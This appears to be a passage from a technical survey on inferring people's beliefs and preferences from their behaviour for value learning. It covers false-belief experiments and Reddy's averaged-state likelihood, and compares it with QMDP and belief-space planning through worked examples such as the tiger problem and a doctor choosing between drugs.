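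Lewis separated two readings of "people are rational". One is a rule for using the words "belief" and "desire", under which nothing counts as a person's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the principles. The other is a factual claim about how well people choose, namely that almost everyone has some set of beliefs and desires that does fit.

Even Lewis's factual claim is only that a suitable set exists. Value learning needs much more. The onlooker who watched Ruth needed to know that a coffee drinker with her belief would go to the corner 87 per cent of the time, and that number came from a particular $\beta$, rule for revising beliefs and way of planning. The philosophical argument gives a good reason to include beliefs in a model of action, but no reason to think that people revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule or plan well.

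### How people read each other

Psychologists have also tested whether ordinary people use a belief-based model to understand one another. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test, the **false-belief task**, in 1983. A child hears about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Children aged three and four generally pointed to where it really was, while most of those over six pointed to where Maxi had left it.

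The youngest children gave the answer the true-state model predicts, and the older ones gave the answer the belief-based model predicts. The test can distinguish the two models because Maxi's belief is false.

Researchers have since reported signs of the same ability in infants, using nonverbal tests, though some explain those results by learned associations between people, objects and places. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of explanation in adults, using questions that ask for degrees of belief and desire.

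In the main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene. He would have stopped at once if he had liked Korean best, and he would have stayed at the Lebanese truck if he had preferred Lebanese to Korean.

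Baker and colleagues' model makes these inferences by running a model of the student backwards. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans a route to the food he likes, with a small cost for every step. Let $b_0$ be his belief before he looks, $o$ what he sees, $b_1$ his belief afterwards, $R$ his reward function and $s$ the state. For a single action $a$, an onlooker's conclusions follow from:

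$$P(b_0, b_1, R, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, R)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, R, s)$$

From right to left, the factors represent the onlooker's starting assumptions, what the student would see in that state, how seeing it would change his belief, and how likely he would then be to act as he did. The last factor uses the Boltzmann formula. The full model repeats the calculation along the whole walk.

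The team compared this model with three alternatives. The first is a true-state model, which assumes that the student already knows which trucks are where. The second lets him form beliefs but assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third doesn't model his mind, and predicts ratings directly from features of his movement, such as whether he is heading towards a truck.

Sixteen adults rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenes. In another experiment, 176 people saw the path of someone looking for a food cart, but not the carts, and had to work out where each cart stood. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scene he looked at the north spot, then at the west spot, and returned to the north without checking the east. People overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north and that A was in the west but closed.

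The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Baker and colleagues fitted the models to some scenes and tested them on others.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True-state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
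| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-state model predictably fails on beliefs because it cannot represent a false one. Its lower score on desires is better evidence for modelling beliefs. The model assumes the student knew that the Lebanese truck was round the corner, which makes his detour pointless, so it has no good way to infer that he wanted a truck that was not there. An observer who ignores beliefs therefore also differs from human judges about what people want.

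The belief ratings alone would not be enough to favour the belief-based model over the movement-only model, which matched them almost as well. But the movement-only model needed five fitted weights to do this, another five for desires and 48 for the carts. The belief-based model also predicted desires less finely than 0.91 suggests. The scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The model predicted the differences between types very well, but within a type its predictions of desire had almost no relation to people's ratings, which hardly varied.

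### Attribution and accuracy

These experiments are good evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they cannot show that the attributions are correct, because the "student" was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes in which no rational plan would explain the path, so the results do not show how people interpret the kind of behaviour that interested Stich.

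Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect too much rationality of each other. Walking to food is an ancient problem that humans may well solve efficiently, and onlookers may expect the same efficiency in settings where people choose badly. That would explain why people find demonstrations of irrational choice so surprising.

People can update soundly from a mistaken starting point. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people chose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and a stranger, while others predicted the choices. A Bayesian model described the predictors' learning better than the non-Bayesian alternatives did. The predictors were right that people mostly favour themselves, but they began by expecting people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choosers' decisions showed the reverse.

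### Language models with a belief step

Baker and colleagues could list every possible arrangement of the trucks, but nobody can list every possibility for a family deciding whether to flee a wildfire, so researchers have turned to language models to supply the possibilities. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems. MuMToM (2024) uses a language model to interpret descriptions and estimate how likely each action would be, within a planning model that people specified in advance. AutoToM (2025) also uses the language model to propose what the person might believe.

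Chen and colleagues object that such systems treat beliefs as fixed and separate. In their model, a resident holds several beliefs at once, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". When new information arrives, a language model assesses each belief twice, once assuming the resident already held it and once assuming they did not. The system weights the two assessments by how probable the earlier belief was. It also learns which beliefs strengthen or weaken each other, and uses the combined beliefs to predict whether the resident will wait, look for information or leave. Chen and colleagues report that their model predicts actions better on several sets of real evacuation data, and that the beliefs it infers change over time in ways consistent with human reasoning.

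The training data contain no record of what residents believed, so a system that swapped the meanings of "in danger" and "not in danger" throughout would fit the actions equally well. Chen and colleagues prevent this by tying each belief to the language model's reading of the sentence that expresses it. The language model thus fills the role of Lewis's charitable interpreter by supplying an estimate of what someone with this evidence would probably believe.

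Their system has no reward function, however. It learns from data which actions tend to follow which beliefs, which is enough for prediction, and does not calculate which action would serve the resident best. Rawat and Rust point out that researchers must assume rationality to infer people's preferences, but not to summarise their behaviour. To learn whether a family stayed for the sake of the house or because they thought the fire would miss it, a system still needs a rule for how beliefs and preferences together produce an action.

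## The action likelihood as an average over believed states

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy and colleagues use a simple rule to combine beliefs with preferences. They take the policy that a person would follow if they knew the state, and average it over the states that the person thinks possible:

$$P(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}; \theta) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; b_\theta(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})\; ds_t$$

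The left-hand side is the action likelihood at time $t$, given the person's observations so far ($o_{0:t}$) and previous actions ($a_{0:t-1}$). On the right, $\pi$ is the policy for someone who knows the state, and $b_\theta$ is the person's belief, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the observer does not know about how the person forms beliefs. If there are only a few possible states, the integral is a weighted sum.

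This formula is the **averaged-state likelihood**, and each part of it adds an assumption about the person.

### A policy for someone who knows the state

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes from the true-state model, and an observer can only work it out if they know the task. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user could write down a reward function, from which a computer can calculate a near-optimal policy by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. For a simple task, a programmer can write the policy by hand. In the video game Lunar Lander, one of their tasks, the player has to keep a descending spacecraft level, and the policy is to fire whichever thruster counters the tilt.

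The model so far assumes that the person is right about how the world responds to actions. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) relaxes this assumption. It writes $\pi$ as the softmax rule and calculates the action values from the person's internal dynamics model, which may be wrong. The same formula then covers a pilot who misjudges both where the craft is and how it will respond to the controls.

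### A rule for forming beliefs

The observer cannot see the belief $b_\theta$, but can often see what the person had to go on. The formula therefore needs a rule that leads from observations to beliefs. When there are few states, Reddy and colleagues use the **Bayesian filter**:

$$b(s_t) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t) \int P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; b(s_{t-1})\; ds_{t-1}$$

The integral updates the old belief to account for the person's last action. The factor in front of it then corrects the result for the new observation, as Ruth corrected her belief about the café when she saw the light.

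Suppose Nadia, who cannot see, is walking through a house with a phone that names nearby objects. She thinks she is equally likely to be outside the kitchen or outside the study, and steps through the door. She now thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. The phone then says "sofa", which it does 40 per cent of the time in the study and 10 per cent of the time in the kitchen. The probability she assigns to being in the study rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent.

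But if someone bought the sofa last week and Nadia doesn't know where it went, she learns nothing from the word and her belief stays at 50 per cent. $\theta$ represents this kind of difference. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, users navigated a grid using messages about nearby objects and a map that left some objects out. $\theta$ was a single number between 0 and 1 that set how much weight the user gave to messages about the missing objects. At 1, the user interpreted these messages as well as someone with a full map, and at 0 the user ignored them.

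The filter becomes impractical when the state is something like the full position and motion of a vehicle, and it needs probabilities that the observer may not have. The alternative is a neural network $f_\theta$ that takes in the whole sequence of observations and actions and produces a single best estimate of the state. The belief is then a bell curve of fixed width around that estimate:

$$b_\theta(s_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\; f_\theta(o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}),\; \sigma^2 I\big)$$

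Here $\theta$ is the set of weights in the network. The network can represent people who do not follow Bayes' rule, so using it requires far fewer assumptions about how they reason. But it restricts their beliefs more, to bell curves of fixed width. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot describe someone who thinks a car is in either the left lane or the right lane but certainly not between them. Because the width is fixed, the modelled person never becomes more or less certain.

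Later researchers have tried other rules. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who reason correctly from a faulty memory. At each step, a remembered sighting turns into a blank with probability $\theta$. Losing a memory also changes what the earlier evidence seems to show, so the model recalculates the belief from everything the person still remembers instead of just updating the previous belief. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates what a simulated person in a household believes by passively monitoring them, and assumes that they perceive everything in view perfectly.

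### No other link between the state and the action

The true state does not appear in the formula. It affects what the person observes, and therefore what they believe. Once the belief is fixed, the true state makes no further difference to the action, so Nadia will not turn towards the kitchen just because it is there.

This requires the observer to have a full record of what the person perceived. If Nadia smells coffee and the record contains only the phone's messages, she will seem to know things she could not know. The opposite mistake is to assume that people observed things they didn't. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots that work alongside people usually assume the person can see the whole scene. In the paper's own model, $\theta$ is the width of the person's field of view, and the robot infers it from what the person does.

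Under these assumptions, the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability, provided that the person acts as if one particular state were true and picks that state with probability equal to their belief in it. *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022) describes artificial agents that do this by drawing a state from their belief and passing it to a policy. It is less clear that uncertain people choose this way. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) instead averages the value of each action over the possible states before applying the softmax rule.

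### Fitting the rule to behaviour

The observer now looks for the $\theta$ that makes the person's recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\text{attempts}} \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}; \theta)$$

In Reddy and colleagues' procedure, the system starts with a guess at $\theta$ and records what the user sees and does while attempting a task. Afterwards, the user reveals the task, and the system computes a near-optimal policy for it. The system then adjusts $\theta$ in small steps, each of which makes the recorded actions more probable, and repeats the process after the next attempt. Fu and colleagues instead list several possible fields of view and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every action, so their robot also has a measure of its uncertainty.

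The observer fits only the rule that leads from observations to beliefs, and one value of $\theta$ has to account for everything the person did, so the observer cannot choose a new belief for every action. If Nadia ignores the sofa on Monday, the model has to predict that she will ignore it on Tuesday. This partly answers Dennett's worry that an observer can make any behaviour look rational by inventing beliefs to suit. Some of the worry remains with a large neural network, which has enough free parameters to fit a short record in many ways. Even a small model can need a lot of data. In the grid task, where $\theta$ was a single number, Reddy and colleagues found one person's actions too noisy to learn from and pooled several people's.

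They ask about the task because the formula multiplies two unknowns. As with Ben and the anchovies, an observer who has to guess both the goal and the belief can explain the same action with different pairs of the two. Fu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they found that inferring what a person can see is closely tied to inferring what the person is trying to do. They warned that a method that ignores either one may attribute the person's actions to the wrong cause.

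The system can ask the question after the attempt is over because it needs the answer only to learn $\theta$. When it helps someone, it tries to make their beliefs accurate, which is useful whatever they want to do. Users can therefore take on new tasks without telling the system first.

This is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, which takes the person's beliefs as given and infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues avoid inferring rewards, but Reddy's thesis suggests that the same training methods could help researchers learn a model of human irrationality, which they need to infer preferences accurately. An observer could first learn $\theta$ from tasks with known goals, then hold it fixed and infer what the person wants elsewhere. That would work only if people form beliefs the same way on both kinds of task and describe their goals accurately when asked.

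### When the person is certain

Suppose the person is certain of one state, $\hat{s}$. All the weight in the average then falls on that state, and the integral disappears:

$$P(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}; \theta) = \pi(a_t \mid \hat{s})$$

If $\hat{s}$ is the true state and the person is also right about how the world responds to actions, this is the true-state model. An observer who uses the averaged-state likelihood can therefore still conclude that someone knew the facts.

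If $\hat{s}$ is not the true state, the person acts just as well, but for the wrong situation. Someone who is certain and wrong makes the same mistake reliably rather than behaving erratically, and a more skilful person makes it more reliably.

Reddy and colleagues use this simpler version for Lunar Lander. They assume that the player reads one definite, possibly distorted, angle from the tilt indicator. An S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters converts the displayed angle into the angle the player believes, and the player fires the thruster that would be correct for that believed angle. This also means they don't have to calculate the integral.

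### Seven journeys out of ten

Tom's train home leaves from the left platform on some evenings and from the right on others. Suppose that people who know which platform it is go to the correct one 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise go to the wrong one because they are looking at their phones. A loudspeaker announces the platform, but it crackles. On ten evenings when the train leaves from the left, Tom goes left seven times.

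An observer who uses the averaged-state likelihood, and knows that Tom wants to catch the train, has one number to find. Let $\theta$ be the probability Tom gives to "left" after he hears the announcement. He would go left 90 per cent of the time if the train were on the left, and 10 per cent of the time if it were on the right, so:

$$0.7 = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \theta)$$

This gives $0.8\,\theta = 0.6$, so $\theta$ is 0.75. Tom makes as few slips as anyone else, but he is only 75 per cent sure of the platform.

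A true-state observer assumes that Tom knows the train is on the left. People who know this choose correctly with odds of 9 to 1 (natural log-odds of 2.20), while Tom's odds are 7 to 3 (log-odds of 0.85). Under the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds equal $\beta$ times the difference in value between the two options, so the observer has to reduce that product to 39 per cent of its normal size to fit Tom's choices. The observer therefore concludes that Tom is either less careful than other people or cares less about catching the train.

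The two observers disagree more as Tom's belief gets further from the truth:

| Tom's belief in "left" | How often he goes left | What the true-state observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | He is as careful and as keen as anyone |
| 75% | 70% | He is much less careful, or cares much less |
| 50% | 50% | He doesn't care, or chooses at random |
| 0% | 10% | He wants to miss the train |

In the last row, the observer can fit the behaviour only by attributing the wrong wishes to Tom, as with the drivers who avoided the ring road.

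The figure of 75 per cent depends on the policy we assume for informed people, so an error in that policy causes an error in the estimated belief. If informed people went to the correct platform only 80 per cent of the time, the same seven journeys would imply a belief of 83 per cent. If they did so only 70 per cent of the time, the journeys would imply that Tom was certain of the correct platform.

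Ten journeys are also weak evidence. Going left on seven of them is only about 4.6 times as likely if Tom is 75 per cent sure as if he is certain, and someone who knew the platform would still go left exactly seven times in ten about 6 per cent of the time. Going left on 70 journeys out of 100 would be more than four million times as likely if Tom were 75 per cent sure as if he were certain.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether Tom is unsure on any particular evening. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) in which getting information takes effort, so people first decide how attentive to be and then act on what they perceive. The probability of an action is again an average, this time over what the person might perceive. If Tom heard "left" clearly on three evenings out of four and misheard it as "right" on the fourth, he could be certain of what he heard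 every time and still go left 70 per cent of the time.

### Telling him the platform

Both observers fit the ten journeys perfectly, so we cannot tell from those journeys which observer is right. The two observers make different predictions about what Tom will do if someone tells him the platform. He will go left 90 per cent of the time if his problem was a mistaken or uncertain belief, but still 70 per cent of the time if he already knew the platform.

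Suppose he then goes left on 18 of the next 20 evenings. That result is about ten times more likely under the first prediction than under the second. It would not be quite conclusive, because telling a careless person the platform may also make him pay attention. A fairer test would be to wait until the announcement is over, then name the platform on some evenings and only remind him to concentrate on others. If naming the platform makes a difference but the reminder doesn't, he probably lacked information.

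The two readings also call for different kinds of help. A helper who thinks Tom is unsure would put the platform number on his phone. Reddy and colleagues built their method for this kind of help: their system chooses what to show the user so that the user's predicted belief comes as close as possible to the system's own.

A helper who thinks Tom knows the platform but is careless would see no point in telling him, and would try to correct his actions, perhaps by stopping him when he turns the wrong way. Reddy's thesis also includes a helper like this, a software co-pilot that adjusts a pilot's commands in Lunar Lander without modelling the pilot's beliefs. One of the simulated pilots was nearly optimal but made random errors on up to 30 per cent of its moves. With the co-pilot, its success rate rose from 15 to 24 per cent and its crash rate fell from 70 to 16 per cent. More information would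 not have helped that pilot, because it already had the information it needed.

If the helper decides that Tom doesn't care much about the train, the considerate thing to do is leave him alone, so he will keep missing a train he wants to catch.

Giving people more information is not always the best response to a false belief, however. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant for simulated users with imperfect memories, who had to see an object and then walk to the matching place. The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to give moderately forgetful users more help of both kinds. Users with the worst memories would have forgotten a reminder almost at once, so it told them which way to go.

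## Three meanings of acting rationally on an uncertain belief

After Ruth sees the lit window, she thinks the corner café is 82 per cent likely to be open. The averaged-state likelihood then gives her a 79 per cent chance of setting out for the corner, whereas the first calculation gave 87 per cent from the same belief, rewards and rationality coefficient. The results differ because the first calculation averaged the value of each walk over the two states before applying the Boltzmann formula, while the averaged-state likelihood applies the formula within each state and then averages the probabilities.

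A difference of eight percentage points hardly matters for a walk to a café, but when the stakes are higher, the order of the two steps can determine whether a model predicts caution or recklessness. Neither order gives a person a reason to find out more before acting. An observer needs a third calculation to include that reason.

### A drug that is never the best choice

Averaging the values first is known as the **QMDP rule**:

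$$P(a \mid b) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)\Big)$$

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP as a shortcut for computers that have to plan under uncertainty. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the state is always visible, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ of that problem. The original rule averages $Q(s,a)$ over the states, weighted by the belief, and picks the action with the highest average. The Boltzmann formula allows for errors by giving actions with lower averages some probability of being chosen.

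The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1991 case, quoted in Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), shows how far this rule can differ from the averaged-state likelihood. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Jackson thought it clear that she should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

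Jackson's case has no numbers. Suppose that partial relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −100, and that $\beta$ is 1.

| | B is the cure | C is the cure | Average at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

If Jill knew whether B or C was the cure, she would prescribe the cure 88 per cent of the time and A 12 per cent. The averaged-state likelihood therefore gives A a probability of 12 per cent and B and C 44 per cent each, so it predicts that Jill will kill her patient 44 per cent of the time. Under the QMDP rule, A is 53 units better than either alternative, so she almost always prescribes it.

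A higher rationality coefficient makes the first prediction worse. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of A falls towards zero, and no value of $\beta$ raises it above 48 per cent. Jill's belief doesn't affect this probability, since A has the same 12 per cent chance in both states. Making death ten times as bad doesn't help either. Someone who knows which drug is the poison already has almost no chance of choosing it, and the prediction averages only the choice probabilities of someone with that knowledge, so a larger loss barely changes it. The QMDP rule takes the full loss into account, and Jill would switch to B only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that it was the cure.

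This matters for anyone trying to learn what Jill wants. Suppose an observer knows that she can't tell B from C, and is 90 per cent sure that she values a cure at 10 and partial relief at 8. Otherwise, she values them the other way round, perhaps because she distrusts strong drugs. She prescribes A. With the averaged-state likelihood, the observer's confidence that she prefers a cure drops to 55 per cent, and then to 14 per cent if she treats a second patient the same way. With the QMDP rule, it correctly stays at 90 per cent, because she would prescribe A under either set of values. Her choice shows that she doesn't want to poison anyone, but it shows very little about how she ranks a cure against relief.

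Such options are common. Someone who spreads their savings over twenty companies knows that one of them will do better than the twenty together, so spreading the savings is not the best choice in any state. An observer using the averaged-state likelihood would have to attribute this choice to carelessness or a liking for owning many kinds of share.

Mason reports that Fred Feldman disagrees with Jackson and holds that the right thing to do in a case like this is whatever would actually turn out best. Feldman's view is about what Jill ought to do, while an observer only needs to predict what she will do. Mason also notes that expected value may not always be the right way to handle uncertainty, and that choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad may sometimes be better. Jill would prescribe A by that standard too, so the case counts against the averaged-state likelihood but does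 not show that people compute averages.

The choice of rule also affects the beliefs an observer infers. Tom's seven journeys out of ten implied that he was 75 per cent sure of the platform. Under the QMDP rule they imply that he was 69 per cent sure, assuming that both possible mistakes are equally bad for him.

### Paying to listen

The QMDP rule also has a flaw, which appears when people can learn something before committing to a choice. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the **tiger problem** as an example. A player stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Once the player opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger placed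 at random.

The full solution treats the belief itself as the thing that changes from step to step. An action is worth its expected immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the belief the player will hold afterwards, averaged over what they might observe:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o})$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$, and $V$ is the value of the best action for that belief. This is **planning over beliefs**, and problems that require it are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A belief near certainty has a higher value than one near 50–50 because the player can choose better with it. Listening moves the player towards certainty, and is worth doing when the rise in value exceeds the penalty for listening.

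Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best plan is to keep listening until the player has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If both doors are equally likely at the start, the player listens 2.7 times on average and then opens the right door 97 per cent of the time. If listening were only 65 per cent accurate, the player would need to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other.

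In this original version, a player who followed the QMDP rule could behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.95, they too would listen until they had a lead of two. But they would listen only because it was the cheapest way to pass the time. Adding a fourth action, waiting, which costs nothing and reveals nothing, brings out the difference. These are the values at the start, when the player has no idea where the tiger is:

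| | QMDP rule | Planning over beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Open either door | 145 | −26.6 |
| Listen | 189 | 19.4 |
| Wait | 190 | 18.4 |

The figures in the middle column are so high because the rule uses the values for someone who can see the state. A player who always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 at every step, which is worth 200 in total with this discount factor. The rule therefore values waiting for one step at 0.95 × 200, or 190, and listening at 1 less. The player waits, learns nothing, and faces the same calculation at the next step, so they wait for ever, always expecting to know where the tiger is one step later. Someone planning over beliefs knows that waiting won't reveal where the tiger is, so they listen even though it reduces their reward by 1.

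The averaged-state likelihood makes a third prediction. A player who knew where the tiger was would open the other door at once. For a player whose belief is 50–50, the likelihood therefore predicts opening a door immediately, each one about half the time, and losing 45 on average.

Engineers know this weakness of the QMDP rule well. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes the rule as assuming that uncertainty "will magically disappear after the next action", which leaves no reason to gather information. The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) treats the rule's values as an upper bound on the true values. In the tiger problem, this bound is about ten times too high. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) concludes that policies based on the rule are inherently suboptimal because they never weigh the benefit of reducing uncertainty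 against immediate reward.

The assumption is sometimes true, as it is for Ruth, who learns the answer at the café door. It fails when people must act to get information. For example, when a couple pay for a survey before buying a house, the QMDP rule assigns no value to what they learn from it. With $\beta$ at 1, the rule gives the tiger player a 27 per cent chance of listening at the start, while planning over beliefs gives 72 per cent. An observer who relied on the rule and saw people listen repeatedly would conclude that they enjoy listening.

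Planning over beliefs is therefore the only one of these calculations that can be called rational without qualification, but it is also by far the hardest. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and Kaelbling and colleagues describe the general model as quite difficult to solve. An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning would have to solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward function. The difficulty is also a reason to doubt that people solve it in their heads.

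### Acting on a single guess

The best defence of the averaged-state likelihood is that people may choose the way it assumes, by drawing one possible state from their belief and acting as if it were true.

Acting on only one or a few imagined possibilities, or samples, can be a sensible use of time. Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many samples a person should take when sampling takes time, and found that very few may earn the most over a long run of decisions. For example, suppose someone makes a series of choices between two options, with evidence that points to the right one 75 per cent of the time. Each sample takes one second, and carrying out the choice takes ten. Acting on one sample gives the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time, or 3.4 right choices a minute. Going with the majority of three samples raises the accuracy to 67 per cent,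 but the extra time cuts the rate to 3.1 a minute. Guessing without any samples gives 3.0 a minute.

The argument relies on mistakes doing little harm. If Jill imagines a single case, she again prescribes A 12 per cent of the time. If she imagines two and averages the values, half the time she will picture one case of each kind and see the danger, and the probability of A rises to 56 per cent. With ten it is 99.8 per cent. The averaged-state likelihood thus corresponds to one sample, and the QMDP rule to unlimited samples. A person might well use few samples when choosing a supermarket queue and many when prescribing a drug, so an observer who has measured them in the supermarket cannot assume the same number applies in the surgery.

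The averaged-state likelihood also requires the person's guess about the state to vary. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) describes a different shortcut, in which a system always acts as if the most likely state were the true one. A person who did this with a 60 per cent belief would act on it every time, but the averaged-state likelihood would wrongly predict that they do so only six times in ten. Like the other two shortcuts, this one ignores how uncertain the belief is and never leads anyone to seek information, so the belief may never change.

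A separate defence of the integral interprets its weights as the observer's uncertainty rather than the doctor's. Suppose that some doctors are certain B is the cure, the others are certain it is C, and the observer doesn't know which kind of doctor Jill is. The formula then correctly predicts 44 per cent for B and 44 per cent for C.

For one action, these two defences make the same prediction, but their predictions differ once Jill sees a second patient. If she imagines a fresh possibility each time, she will prescribe B and then C 19 per cent of the time, and B twice 19 per cent of the time. If she holds one definite, unchanging belief, she will almost never prescribe B and then C, and she will prescribe B twice 39 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes she has a definite belief should therefore calculate the probability of the whole series of actions under each possible belief,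 and average only at the end. Reddy and colleagues average separately at every step and multiply the results, which fits a person who guesses afresh each time. They also introduce the formula as a model of actions that are rational with respect to the user's own beliefs, so interpreting the average as the observer's uncertainty is a repair to their account and not what they set out to do.

In the Lunar Lander task, the modelled player is certain of the craft's angle, so it makes no difference whether an observer averages policies or values. The averaged-state likelihood is also more practical there because it needs only a policy, while the QMDP rule needs a value for every action, including those no sensible player would take.

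### Which rule the belief-inference papers use

Reddy and colleagues are unusual in averaging policies. In Evans and colleagues' model of the traveller tempted by doughnuts, the agent plans over beliefs. It chooses by the expected value of each action under its current belief, taking into account what it may observe later and how it will then choose. The model can therefore represent someone who takes a detour past a restaurant to see whether it is open. The agent in Baker and colleagues' food-truck model also plans over beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* averages action values, which is closer to the QMDP rule.

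Zhu and colleagues also plan over beliefs. Their forgetful users gain only information by going to look at the object that tells them where to walk, so a model that gave information no value would leave out the central step of the task. Planning over beliefs takes extra computation, and they work out the policies in advance for a small set of possible memory strengths.

"The person acts rationally on their beliefs" therefore means different things in these papers, so their results are not interchangeable. A belief fitted under one decision rule can predict the wrong actions under another, as the two estimates for Tom show.

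### Choosing how much to find out

In the tiger problem, listening reduces the reward by a fixed amount and has a fixed accuracy, but people can usually decide how closely to look. For example, they can skim a contract or make the effort to read every clause. Economists study this choice as **rational inattention**, an idea that comes largely from Christopher Sims, who modelled human attention as a communication channel with limited capacity.

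Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the usual model in two stages. The person first chooses an attention strategy $\phi$, which fixes how likely each observation is in each state, so as to maximise

$$R(\phi) - K(\phi)$$

where $R(\phi)$ is the expected reward from acting as well as possible on what they then observe, and $K(\phi)$ is the cost of paying that much attention. Then they make the observation, revise their belief by Bayes' rule and take the best action for it.

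Suppose Jill can order a test that identifies the cure 99 per cent of the time and takes 1 unit of effort. Acting on the result is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. For a skin complaint, that is 0.9 better than prescribing A, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't order the test. For a more painful condition, in which partial relief is worth only 2, acting on the result is 6.9 better, so she orders the test. A test that was right 85 per cent of the time would be worthless in both cases, because she would prescribe A whatever it showed.

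Jill's ignorance about the skin drugs is therefore partly her own choice, and it depends on what she wants. This complicates the plan to fit a person's belief rule on tasks with known goals and reuse it elsewhere. If the stakes differ between the two kinds of task, people may look harder at one than the other, and the rule will not carry over.

But an analyst can also use this dependence. Krishnamurthy presents a test for an analyst who repeatedly sees the true state and the person's action, but never what the person perceived. The test requires at least two settings with different rewards. From how often each action occurs in each state, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state when the person takes a given action. The analyst then looks for rewards and attention costs that satisfy two conditions. First, given those probabilities, no other action would have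 been better on average. Second, the person could not have gained overall by swapping their attention between settings.

Both conditions are sets of linear inequalities, so a computer can check whether they have a solution. If they do, some combination of wants and attention costs explains the behaviour; otherwise, the person is not rationally inattentive in this sense. Krishnamurthy extends the test to people who gather evidence until they decide to stop, as the tiger player does. The extended test assumes that the person starts with the same belief and faces the same cost of attention in every setting, and in theory it requires unlimited data.

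Even then the result is a range of possible rewards and costs. Someone who rarely checks the expiry date on their milk may find checking a nuisance, or may not much mind sour milk. Watching them in one situation can't show which explanation is right. Making sour milk matter more, say by having them host a guest with a weak stomach, would at least rule out some explanations.

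## Experiments that infer mistaken beliefs from actions

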